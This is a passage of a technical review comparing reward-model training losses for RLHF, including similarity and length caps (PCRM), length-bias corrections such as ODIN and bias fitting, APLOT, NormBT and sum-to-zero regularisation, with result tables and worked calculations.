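| None (starting model) | 65.75% | 55.77% |
| No cap | 72.73% | 60.13% |
| Random cap | 70.81% | 59.75% |
| Fixed cap | 69.34% | 60.71% |
| Length cap | 73.52% | 62.30% |
| Similarity cap | 75.91% | 62.61% |

| DPO training | PandaLM win rate | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 75.64% | 60.96% |
| Length cap | 77.02% | 61.11% |
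| Similarity cap | 78.11% | 63.91% |

After PPO, the GPT-4 win rate was 2.5 points higher with the similarity cap than with no cap, or about 20 of the 805 prompts, and 2.2 points higher with the length cap. Either gain could easily be chance, because a win rate near 60% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has one of about 2.4 points. Using the same prompts for each comparison probably reduces the latter a little.

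The similarity cap gained 3.0 points under DPO. Its average gain across DPO and PPO is 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 if the two gains are independent, which is mild evidence for the cap. The length cap gained only 0.15 points under DPO according to GPT-4, or about one prompt. PandaLM favours both caps in both settings, by 0.8 to 3.2 points, but it judged the same policies, so its results are not independent confirmation.

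These standard errors leave out differences between training runs, and the controls give a rough idea of how much uncertainty those differences add. With PandaLM as the judge, the fixed-cap policy scored 3.4 points below the uncapped one, a larger difference than the similarity cap's gain of 3.2 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, it scored 0.6 points above. If the fixed cap was about as loose as the published similarity caps, it can hardly have affected reward-model training with margins below 0.4, and most of the 3.4 points must be noise.

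Zhou and colleagues tested the trained policies at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1 (a higher temperature makes the sampling more random). They generated answers three times at each temperature and averaged the PandaLM scores. The similarity cap beat the uncapped reward model at every temperature, and the length cap beat it at most of them. This makes it less likely that the caps did better because of a lucky set of sampled answers. But all the answers came from the same trained policies, so the check cannot show whether a second training run would produce the same ranking.

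The researchers attribute the similarity cap's advantage over the length cap to the meaning that embeddings capture. On PPO dialogue, the two caps' win rates differ by only 0.3 points, or two or three prompts, when GPT-4 is the judge. The difference is clearer with PandaLM as the judge, at 2.4 points.

### The collapse of the summarisation controls

ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears, in the same order, in the policy's summary. BARTScore rates a text by the probability the language model BART assigns to it, and values closer to zero are better.

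| Reward model for PPO | ROUGE-L | BARTScore | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.93 | −6.31 | 41.83% |
| No cap | 25.10 | −5.17 | 70.53% |
| Random cap | 24.03 | −6.02 | 50.53% |
| Fixed cap | 24.87 | −6.09 | 52.21% |
| Length cap | 22.76 | −4.90 | 71.87% |
| Similarity cap | 25.97 | −5.34 | 72.52% |

The length cap raised the GPT-4 win rate by 1.3 points, and the similarity cap raised it by 2.0 points. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many summaries GPT-4 judged. If the two win rates are independent, a gain of 2.0 points would equal two standard errors with about 4,100 summaries.

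The random cap cut the win rate by 20 points, from 70.53 to 50.53, and the fixed cap cut it by 18, although both lowered reward-model accuracy by only half a point. The figures 70.53 and 50.53 differ by a single digit, but a misprint is unlikely because the fixed cap did almost as badly and BARTScore also fell with both caps. The two policies achieved about a third of the improvement that the uncapped reward model produced by GPT-4's judgement, and about a fifth to a quarter by BARTScore.

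Zhou and colleagues take the controls as evidence that a cap needs meaningful information about the pair. Whether this follows depends on the missing cap values. If the fixed cap was 5, its turning point would be 2.5 for every pair, compared with 2.5 to 3.6 for the similarity cap over the plotted range. Such a small difference could hardly explain a 20-point drop, so something else must have gone wrong in the control runs.

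If the fixed cap was instead much tighter, say 1, the turning point would be 0.5, and the reward model's margins would shrink several times over while its ranking stayed almost the same. With an unchanged KL penalty, the policy would then stay closer to the starting model, as both control policies seem to have done. This would also explain why the dialogue controls did not collapse, since the margins there were already small. If the cap was this tight, the controls failed because their scores were too small, which rescaling could have corrected.

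A better control would shuffle the similarity caps among the pairs, which would keep the same cap values and remove only their link to each pair's similarity. The random caps may have been generated this way, but the paper does not say so.

Later work by members of the same group supports the idea that accuracy alone does not determine how well a policy learns. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same preference labels to train ordinary reward models and generative ones that compared two responses. The generative models ranked pairs much better, but most of that advantage did not carry over to the policy when its reward was the probability the generative model assigned to its response being better than a reference. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy scored 31.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, against 30.5% with the ordinary reward model. The score rose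 to 36.4% when the reward was instead the number of the policy's other responses that each response beat.

The reinforcement learning algorithm in that experiment rescales the rewards for each prompt to a standard spread, so the overall size of the scores cannot explain the gain. The scores' order or relative spacing must have improved, partly because each response appeared in more comparisons. The result shows that a policy can gain much more or much less from the same reward model, but not that small scores caused the collapse in PCRM's controls.

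Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, found a closer link between reward models and policies. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and tested how well a simple classifier could read qualities such as helpfulness and correctness from the hidden states. For each of the six qualities, the classifier's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the win rate of PPO-trained policies. This is compatible with the PCRM result because the ten reward models differed in data and size, whereas PCRM's controls differed in their loss. Changing the loss can alter the gaps between scores while leaving the information in the hidden states much the same.

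The length cap's ROUGE-L of 22.76 is also odd, because it is below the starting model's 22.93 even though the same policy has the best BARTScore in the table. Zhou and colleagues attribute the conflict to these measures' probably weak correlation with human judgement. Another possible cause is a change in summary length, which can reduce overlap with the reference without making a summary worse, but the paper does not report the lengths.

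### Replications and later comparisons

No independent group appears to have replicated PCRM or PCDPO or included either in a later comparison. A non-exhaustive search in October 2026 found citing papers only from the same group, at Northeastern University in Shenyang. *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models* (2024) lists PCRM among its references, and Huo and colleagues cite it in passing.

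Three of PCRM's six authors also worked on the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. That study lists the spacing of rewards, which is also the concern behind PCRM, as one of two properties a good reward needs. However, it cites PCRM only in passing and describes its scalar reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

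## What length and similarity features measure and what they cost

Compute is a poor reason to choose one similarity feature over another, because even the more compute-intensive of the two features that Zhou and colleagues use adds only about half a per cent to the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The features differ much more in what they leave out, and none of them measures whether a difference between two responses matters to people.

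### What each feature computes

The length ratio needs only each response's token count, which the tokeniser already produces. It ignores content, so the answers "yes" and "no" have a ratio of 1 and get the tightest cap, although one of them is wrong. A correct sentence and the same sentence followed by a paragraph of pleasantries have a low ratio and get a loose cap.

BERT similarity takes one pass of the encoder for each response. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass costs two operations per parameter and token, and a training step costs six. The version of BERT that Zhou and colleagues used has about 110 million parameters, so two inputs of 512 tokens cost

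$$2 \times 512 \times (2 \times 1.1 \times 10^{8}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{11}$$

operations. One training step on the same pair with a 7-billion-parameter reward model costs

$$2 \times 512 \times (6 \times 7 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4.3 \times 10^{13}.$$

Computing the similarity therefore adds about 0.5% to the training computation. Since BERT is not trained, a developer can compute each similarity once and store it, which reduces the overhead to less than 0.2% over the three epochs Zhou and colleagues trained for. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would compute the similarities for their 92,900 summarisation pairs in about three and a half minutes. The overhead matters only for small reward models. For a model with 125 million parameters, it would be 29% of the computation in a single epoch.

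BERT's 512-token limit is a bigger drawback. The summarisation inputs ran to 1,024 tokens, so Zhou and colleagues cut the excess from the left. This removes the start of the prompt first, which does little harm when the responses are short summaries. With responses longer than 512 tokens, only their endings would be compared, and two answers with different arguments but the same closing remarks could look almost identical. Truncation also keeps more of the prompt with a short response than with a long one, so part of the measured difference comes from the prompt.

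BERT similarity probably varies so little from pair to pair because both inputs contain the same prompt. Another likely cause is that the vector at BERT's opening marker was trained to predict whether one passage follows another, not to measure similarity in meaning.

Zhou and colleagues suggest ROUGE as an alternative for summarisation, though they did not test it. The standard ROUGE-L algorithm finds the longest sequence of words that two responses share. For two 512-token responses, it fills in a table of about 260,000 cells, which is nearly a million times less work than running BERT. But shared wording is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. "The cat was asleep" has a ROUGE-L of 0.89 with "the cat was not asleep" but only 0.29 with "the animal slept".

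A developer could also compare the reward model's own hidden states. The model already computes them to produce the scores, so comparing them takes only about 20,000 more operations per pair, and they have no separate length limit. However, they change as the model learns, so the developer cannot store them for reuse. *When Distance Distracts* reports that the average distance between the hidden states of two responses shifted considerably during training, and a cap computed from hidden states would shift too. The developer would also have to stop the gradient from flowing through the cap. Otherwise, the model could lower its loss by pushing the hidden states apart to raise the cap.

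| Feature | Operations per pair | When computed | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio | a few | once | content, and which response is longer |
| ROUGE-L | 2.6 × 10⁵ | once | paraphrase and negation |
| BERT similarity | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | once | text beyond 512 tokens |
| Reward model's hidden states | 2 × 10⁴ | every step | differences the model has not learned to represent |
| Optimal-transport matching (APLOT) | 10⁶ | every step | most of the pair's own similarity |

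The last row is an estimate for a batch of 128 pairs and hidden states with 4,096 numbers each. All five features require far fewer operations than the training step, which takes 4.3 × 10¹³.

### Why the length ratio does not cure length bias

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher regardless of quality. A cap based on the length ratio does not specifically counter this bias, because the ratio is the same whichever response is longer. Under the published constants, a pair of answers with 100 and 200 words gets a cap of 14.96 whether labellers preferred the longer or the shorter one.

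The cap could even make the bias slightly worse. Suppose each score is the sum of a quality part and a length part. The cap is tightest when two responses are equally long, but the length parts then cancel, so it restrains only the quality part. The length part distorts the margin most when the lengths differ greatly, and the cap is then too loose to matter. Zhou and colleagues did not report how their reward models' scores vary with length, so the size of this effect is unknown.

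### Remedies that depend on which response is longer

The simplest directional remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every token. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the link between score and length can change during reinforcement learning, because the policy's responses change. A fixed coefficient may then be too weak at one stage and too strong at another.

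Their own method builds the correction into the reward model. The last layer has two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, and the ranking loss applies to their sum. A second term separates them:

$$L_{\text{length}} = |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell).$$

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in a response and ρ is the Pearson correlation over the batch, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates perfectly with it. The length output needs only a few thousand weights, and the developer discards it before training the policy on r_Q alone.

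Unlike the length cap, removing the length output changes margins in opposite directions depending on whether the preferred response is longer or shorter. Suppose that the combined margin is 2 and that the length output adds 0.5 in favour of the longer response. If labellers preferred the longer response, the quality margin is 1.5. If they preferred the shorter one, it is 2.5, because the combined margin includes a 0.5 deduction for length.

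To compare methods, the team trained many policies and plotted how often each beat the starting model against the average length of its responses. At a given length, policies trained with ODIN won more often than those trained with a length penalty, although fewer runs used the penalty.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that ODIN and the length penalty both assume a linear relation between score and length. They first train an ordinary reward model, which acquires the length bias. They then train a small network to predict the model's score from length alone. Finally, they alternate between training the two models, eight steps each. In this stage, the reward model's loss is the ranking loss plus the size of the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The fitted curve of score against length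 rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

The test set came from Anthropic's preference data, and the preferred response was longer in 58% of its pairs. Splitting the pairs by which response was longer shows the bias clearly.

| Reward model | Qwen 7B, all pairs | Preferred longer | Rejected longer | Gemma 9B, all pairs | Preferred longer | Rejected longer |
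|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The ordinary Gemma model did worse than chance when the rejected response was longer. Bias fitting narrowed the gap between the two groups from 33 points to less than 3, but overall accuracy barely changed. Neither the bias nor its correction can be seen from overall accuracy alone, and the published accuracies for PCRM have the same limitation.

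Zhao and colleagues also used each Qwen reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. Bias fitting cut the average response from 254 tokens to 174 and raised the win rate, corrected for the judge's length bias, from 58.6% to 62.2%. But relabelling uses only the order of the scores, so this experiment does not test whether margin sizes improved.

They also question whether zero correlation between score and length is the right target. People often have good reasons to prefer detailed answers, and some prompts ask for them. If thorough answers are better on average, a reward model with no such correlation undervalues them.

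*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal regularisation term to reward-model training and reports better policies than with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Stronger regularisation made the model rank shorter responses higher, which may not be what a developer wants, because reward models no longer always favour longer responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length-related bias in every reward model it tested, but several recent ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones. A length penalty would make that bias worse, so developers need to measure the bias before correcting it.

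A length penalty can have side effects even when it targets the right bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes.

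Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. It may also have a simpler cause, since short answers leave less room for caveats and for working out the answer. Either way, a reward-model benchmark would not reveal the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true quality of every response in a fixed set could not tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, because the trained policy writes different responses. None of the 30 bias-mitigation works they surveyed reported the evidence needed to tell the two apart. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward model from at least two starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery together with correctness.

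### APLOT and the case for larger margins on similar pairs

Using similarity is more controversial than using length. Zhou and colleagues give similar responses a smaller margin because they expect responses with similar text to be similar in quality. *APLOT* treats similar responses as difficult examples that need a larger margin.

APLOT subtracts a minimum margin m_i from the score margin of each pair i, as the *Llama 2* loss does, but computes it from the model instead of from ratings. It starts with a cost for every combination of a preferred response i and a rejected response j in the batch:

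$$C_{ij} = \gamma S_{ij} + (1-\gamma)\,\big(1 - \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big).$$

S is the cosine similarity of the hidden states, r_i and r_j are the two scores, and γ is 0.5. The cost rises with similarity and falls as the predicted gap grows. For two responses to the same prompt with a similarity of 0.95 and a gap of 0.1, the cost is 0.71. For a pair with a similarity of 0.3 and a gap of 3, it is 0.17. APLOT is thus intended to push scores further apart the more alike two responses are, which is the opposite of PCRM's direction.

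The margin is not simply the cost of the pair, however. APLOT uses optimal transport, a method for matching one set of items with another as cheaply as possible, to match all the preferred responses in the batch with all the rejected ones. If T_ij is the share of preferred response i that the method matches with rejected response j, the margin is

$$m_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\,C_{ij}.$$

This step weakens the margin's link to similarity. The matching gives more weight to pairs with a low cost, and two similar responses to the same prompt have a high cost. Suppose the cost of such a pair is 0.71, while the preferred response has a cost of 0.45 with each rejected response to another prompt. At APLOT's setting for how widely the matching spreads, the pair's own cost gets about 7% as much weight as each of the others. In a batch of 128, the margin then depends almost entirely on how the preferred response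 compares with rejected responses to other prompts.

The size of the margin is also unclear. In the printed formulas, the weights on each preferred response's costs add up to 1/N in a batch of N. No cost exceeds 1, so with the team's batch size of 128, no margin could exceed 0.008. That would increase the push on a pair with equal scores by less than half a per cent. A simpler variant, PointMargin, adds up the 128 costs without weights, which would give margins of around 60 and make the push nearly the same for every pair. Both variants reached high accuracy in the team's experiments, so the code probably rescales the margins, a step the formulas omit.

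APLOT's main comparison used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. Its results also need careful reading, because the figures for the other methods came from an earlier paper, not from new runs. *When Distance Distracts* includes five runs of the ordinary loss with the same base model and the same number of pairs from Unified-Feedback.

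| Reward model | RewardBench safety | RewardBench reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, figures quoted in APLOT | 59.9% | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| Ordinary loss, five runs in *When Distance Distracts* | 75.1% | 65.3% | 68.2% |
| APLOT | 80.8% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

APLOT's paper reports an average of 74.1%, but its four category scores average 73.2%. The gain falls from 9 points to 5 against the stronger baseline, and most of the gain on safety disappears. Variation between runs would not explain a 5-point gain. However, APLOT trained for two epochs and adjusted only a small set of added weights, whereas the five runs trained the whole model for one epoch, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin.

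With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the larger Skywork preference dataset, APLOT reached 92.1%. The same table lists a reward model of that size, apparently trained with the ordinary loss, at 91.8%. Further training of an existing Skywork reward model with APLOT raised its average from 92.5% to 93.4%, calculated from the category scores, although the paper prints 94.4%. There was no control given the same amount of further training with the ordinary loss.

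The team also added 20% label noise to 20,000 training pairs by reversing or randomising labels. Average accuracy over three test sets was 76.2% with APLOT and 72.4% with the ordinary loss. Nearly four fifths of that gain came from the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness test set, which is much smaller than the other two. On Unified-Feedback itself, the gain was 0.3 points.

### How representation distance affects learning

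*When Distance Distracts* makes a more precise case for giving similar pairs more attention. For one pair, the size of the ordinary loss's gradient is the product of two factors:

$$\|\nabla L\| = \sigma(-\Delta)\,\|\nabla(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\| \;\le\; \sigma(-\Delta)\, k\,\|u\|.$$

The first factor, σ(−Δ), is the prediction error, the probability the model gives to the wrong response. The second depends on u, the difference between the hidden states of the two responses, and on k, which reflects how strongly the model's other layers respond. For the final linear layer, the gradient norm is exactly σ(−Δ)‖u‖. For the layers below, the formula is an upper bound and assumes that responses with similar hidden states affect the weights similarly.

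Two pairs that the model misranks equally badly can receive very different updates. Among pairs with similar score margins, gradients grew with the distance between the two responses' hidden states. Of the RewardBench categories, reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients, although many of them have one correct and one incorrect answer.

The remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight:

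$$L = -\frac{\bar d}{\|u\| + \epsilon}\,\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and d̄ is a running average of the distance, to which each new batch contributes a tenth. No gradient passes through the weight. A pair at the average distance keeps its ordinary loss, a pair at half that distance has its loss doubled, and a pair at twice that distance has its loss halved. The distance comes from the forward pass, so the method adds almost no computation.

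NormBT makes the gradients of the final layer independent of distance, but margins still grow at different speeds, because a step along u changes the pair's own margin in proportion to the length of u. A pair with a tenth of the distance takes ten times as long to reach a given margin, compared with a hundred times under the ordinary loss. Like the scaled loss, NormBT sets no upper limit on margins.

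The main experiments used two reward models trained on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, and compared NormBT against a minimum margin taken from ratings, the scaled loss and label smoothing.

| Loss | Gemma 2B, average | Gemma 2B, reasoning | Llama 3B, average | Llama 3B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.25% | 75.41% | 74.70% | 71.70% |
| Minimum margin | 71.23% | 72.98% | 74.15% | 69.97% |
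| Scaled | 72.53% | 78.09% | 74.84% | 72.81% |
| Label smoothing | 69.95% | 72.28% | 74.39% | 72.52% |
| NormBT | 73.57% | 80.71% | 76.96% | 76.93% |

The paper reports an average of 75.24% for the ordinary Llama model, but its four category scores average 74.70%. The minimum margin lowered accuracy in both average columns, another unfavourable result for the *Llama 2* term. NormBT raised reasoning accuracy by more than 5 points in both models. On the Skywork dataset, reasoning accuracy rose by 3.3 points for Gemma and 7.6 for Llama. Across the five pairs of runs with 40,000 training pairs, the gain in reasoning was 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

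The choice of distance mattered more than the use of similarity itself. Replacing the distance between final hidden states with cosine similarity lowered Gemma's average to 71.88%, below its average with the ordinary loss. Using hidden states averaged over all tokens lowered it to 69.68%. These results suggest caution in swapping one similarity measure for another, although a weight and a cap use the measure differently.

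Results on other benchmarks give less support to the team's leading example, subtly flawed code. On RM-Bench, which tests fine distinctions, NormBT raised overall accuracy from 57.9% to 59.0%, with the clearest gain on hard comparisons (from 29.5% to 32.5%), but accuracy on code fell from 50.2% to 50.1%. On a set of programming problems in a third benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.07% to 56.09%.

### Two programs that differ by one letter

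In one of the team's examples, the task is to write a Go function that returns the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. The correct program goes through the candidates j and keeps the largest that divides n and passes the test isPrime(j). The faulty one calls isPrime(n) instead, which always fails, so it returns 1 for every input, including 13,195, for which the correct answer is 29. NormBT ranked this pair correctly, and the ordinary reward model did not.

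The programs have the same length, so their length ratio is 1 and PCRM sets the cap at 4.99. Suppose their hidden states are 1 unit apart, the average distance is 5, and their cosine similarity is 0.99. For APLOT, the table uses the pair's own cost as the margin, which is the intended effect, although the matching does not produce it.

| Method | Value for this pair | Push towards a wider gap at Δ = 0 | Margin at which the push stops |
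|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | none | 0.50 | never |
| PCRM, length cap | Δ* = 4.99 | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| APLOT, as intended | m = 0.75 | 0.68 | never |
| NormBT | weight 5 | 2.50 | never |

PCRM hardly slows learning at the start, so it would not by itself cause the reward model to miss the bug. It does harm later, when its cap limits the margin between the working and buggy programs to 2.5, while the margin between two essays can reach 7.5 if one is half as long as the other. A policy trained on these scores could gain three times as much from writing a better essay as from writing a program that works. NormBT would help the reward model find the bug sooner, but the final margin would still depend on how long training lasted.

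If the programs were replaced with two essays that differ by one synonym, the lengths, shared wording and distance between hidden states could all be the same, so each method would treat the essays exactly as it treats the programs. But people would choose between the essays almost at random. PCRM's cap would then be reasonable, though rather loose, while NormBT would push the reward model five times as hard towards whichever essay a single labeller happened to pick.

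*When Distance Distracts* acknowledges both kinds of similar pair. It argues for raising their weight because the training data were curated and the team had removed pairs with identical ratings, so most remaining similar pairs should contain a real difference. It warns that noisy data or near-duplicates would need more care. Its results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues because the two sets come from different kinds of data. Zhou and colleagues tested dialogue and summarisation, where one changed word rarely decides which response is better, while NormBT gained most on reasoning.

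None of the features measures how consistently people would choose the same response. For code, a developer can get a good substitute by running both programs on test cases. For prose, collecting several labels per pair would show whether a changed word affects which response people prefer. With that information, a developer could combine NormBT's weight, to speed up learning on similar pairs, with a cap based on agreement, to limit the final margin. Multiplying the whole capped loss by the weight would not move its turning point. None of the three papers tests this combination.

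## Bounding margins without comparing the responses

A developer can also limit the scores or the training labels directly, without measuring how similar the two responses are. Most of these methods add a line or two to the training code. They apply the same rule to every pair, and several that appear to limit the margin don't stop it from growing.

### Centring scores and shrinking them

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point of the scores open. Eisenstein and colleagues proposed a penalty in 2023 that fixes it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, a study of how to build reward models for images and text, use such a penalty in this form:

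$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta) + \lambda\,(r_{\text{preferred}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2.$$

The penalty depends only on the sum of the two scores, and Δ is their difference. Scores of 1 and −1 have a penalty of zero, as do scores of 100 and −100. If training can set the two scores freely, the slope of the loss with respect to Δ is still −σ(−Δ), and the margin grows as it does without the penalty.

Squaring each score separately has a different effect. Writing s for the sum of the scores, the loss becomes

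$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta) + \lambda\,(r_{\text{preferred}}^2 + r_{\text{rejected}}^2) = -\log \sigma(\Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}(s^2 + \Delta^2).$$

This penalty pulls the margin back with a force of λΔ. On a pair with one label, the pull balances the push of the ranking loss when

$$\Delta\,(1 + e^{\Delta}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

| Penalty strength λ | Best Δ, squared sum | Best Δ, separate squares | Best Δ, separate squares, 75% agreement |
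|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | infinite | 5.25 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | infinite | 3.36 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | infinite | 1.63 | 0.74 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With a λ of 0.1, single-label pairs get a margin close to 1.6, the value that roughly matches how often InstructGPT's labellers agreed. The same λ also lowers the margin on pairs whose labels already reflect disagreement, from 1.10 to 0.74 at 75% agreement.

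Fixing the zero point has little value for reinforcement learning with one reward model, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the best policy. It matters more when a developer combines several reward models, for example by taking the lowest of their scores, because arbitrary offsets would then determine which model's score is used. Even then, a developer can shift the scores after training, as InstructGPT's developers did, without changing the loss.

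### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace poor performance on new data to the hidden states. A score is the product of three quantities:

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi,$$

where w is the weight vector of the final layer, h is the hidden state and ψ is the angle between them. In their experiments the length of w stayed near its starting value of 1. The distance between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses grew throughout training, and so did its spread, with a lengthening tail of very large distances. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues holds the hidden states fixed and lets w grow, so in these models the margins grew in the part that the theorem leaves out.

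The learning rate alone may explain why w hardly changed. Training took 400 steps per epoch at a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the 3-billion-parameter models. Adam, the usual optimiser, can then move a single weight by only about 0.001 per epoch, whereas a typical weight in the final layer starts at about 0.02.

Hong and colleagues hypothesise that the spread in the lengths of the hidden states is a major cause of overfitting. Their remedy is to penalise the average of all the scores in a batch of B pairs:

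$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} -\log\sigma(\Delta_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\bar r^{\,2}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_{i,\text{preferred}} + r_{i,\text{rejected}}\big).$$

The derivative of the squared average with respect to any one score is r̄/B, the same for every score in the batch. The penalty therefore moves both scores of a pair by the same amount and does not act on Δ. It also does not directly limit extreme scores, because scores of 50 and −50 cancel in the average.

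The paper gives a different gradient, in which the pull on each score is proportional to that score, and bases its claim about outliers on it. That gradient comes from penalising the mean of the squared scores, which would bound the margin at 3.9 for λ = 0.01 and at 5.8 for λ = 0.001. But the method's name and the printed loss both suggest that the penalty is on the square of the mean score.

The squared average still has an indirect effect. If batches are random, its expected value is

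$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r^{\,2}] = \mu^2 + \frac{V}{B},$$

where μ is the mean score over the whole dataset and V is the variance, from pair to pair, of a pair's average score. The penalty thus weakly discourages features that raise both scores of a pair together. Length and formatting could be such features, because some prompts draw long, formatted answers from every model. Hong and colleagues did find that the hidden states of the regularised model varied less in length, and that their lengths changed less on new prompts and responses, so something beyond the zero point changed.

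### Four tests of generalisation

To test how well reward models generalise, Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground truth. They trained on 51,200 UltraFeedback prompts, each with two responses from a pool of 17 language models. They then tested on other responses to the same prompts, on new prompts, on responses from four language models outside the pool, and on new prompts answered by those four models.

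Besides the ordinary loss, they compared three alternatives. The first is the hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), which pushes with constant force until the margin reaches m and then stops. This does limit the margin, but the limit ignores how strongly people agree: whether 60% or 99% of the labels favour a response, the best margin is m. The second divides the margin by the size of the two scores:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{preferred}}^2 + r_{\text{rejected}}^2}}\right).$$

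The fraction can't exceed √2, so the predicted probability never exceeds about 80%. But doubling both scores doubles the raw margin without changing the loss, so the raw margin has no limit. The third alternative adds −log σ(r_preferred) − log σ(−r_rejected) to the ordinary loss. These terms push the scores further apart. Hong and colleagues expected this alternative to do worse.

The table gives accuracy for the first test and Kendall's τ for the others. Kendall's τ is the share of response pairs the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly.

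| Loss | Llama 1B, familiar prompts and writers | Llama 1B, new prompts | Llama 1B, new writers | Llama 1B, both new | Qwen 1.5B, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.3% | 0.616 | 0.512 | 0.507 | 0.557 |
| Hinge | 81.1% | 0.610 | 0.517 | 0.513 | 0.556 |
| Divided by score size | 77.9% | 0.558 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.451 |
| Extra push on each score | 80.3% | 0.602 | 0.493 | 0.494 | 0.520 |
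| Sum-to-zero | 81.3% | 0.620 | 0.525 | 0.521 | 0.557 |

Performance falls much more with new writers than with new prompts. The sum-to-zero penalty gives only a small gain for these two models. It raises τ by 0.014 for Llama, which means that Llama ranks an additional 0.7% of the pairs correctly, and by 0.0007 for Qwen. Hong and colleagues report that the gain increases with model size within each family.

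The poor result of the extra push is consistent with their diagnosis, but it may have another cause. That loss requires every preferred response to score above zero and every rejected one to score below zero, whatever the prompt. The reward model must then score the better of two bad answers above the worse of two good ones, which it should not do if its scores are meant to track quality.

### RM-Bench and the trained policy

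In a larger test, Hong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on the Skywork preference data and evaluated them on RM-Bench, where a comparison is hard if the rejected response has the more attractive style and easy if the better response does.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
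| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The reported gain of more than 5% is only in accuracy on hard comparisons. Accuracy on easy ones fell by nearly as much, and overall accuracy did not change. The penalty seems to have made the reward model rely less on style, much as bias fitting made it rely less on length. This trade-off can still be worthwhile. Hong and colleagues cite a finding from RM-Bench that accuracy on hard comparisons best predicted the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy ones hardly predicted it at all.

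The model in the first row is Skywork's published checkpoint, so its training may have differed in other ways. The other three rows differ only in λ, as far as the paper describes them, and show the same trade-off.

Hong and colleagues also examined the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. It was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench for the ordinary model, and 33.5 and 33.6 for the regularised model. They interpreted the ordinary model's increase as a sign of overfitting, since training had confined familiar data to fewer directions than new data used.

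They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter policies with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. In a controlled run that used ArmoRM's score as the true score, the true score stopped rising halfway through training under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the regularised one. With the 8-billion-parameter reward models (λ = 0.001), they measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

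| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Sum-to-zero reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

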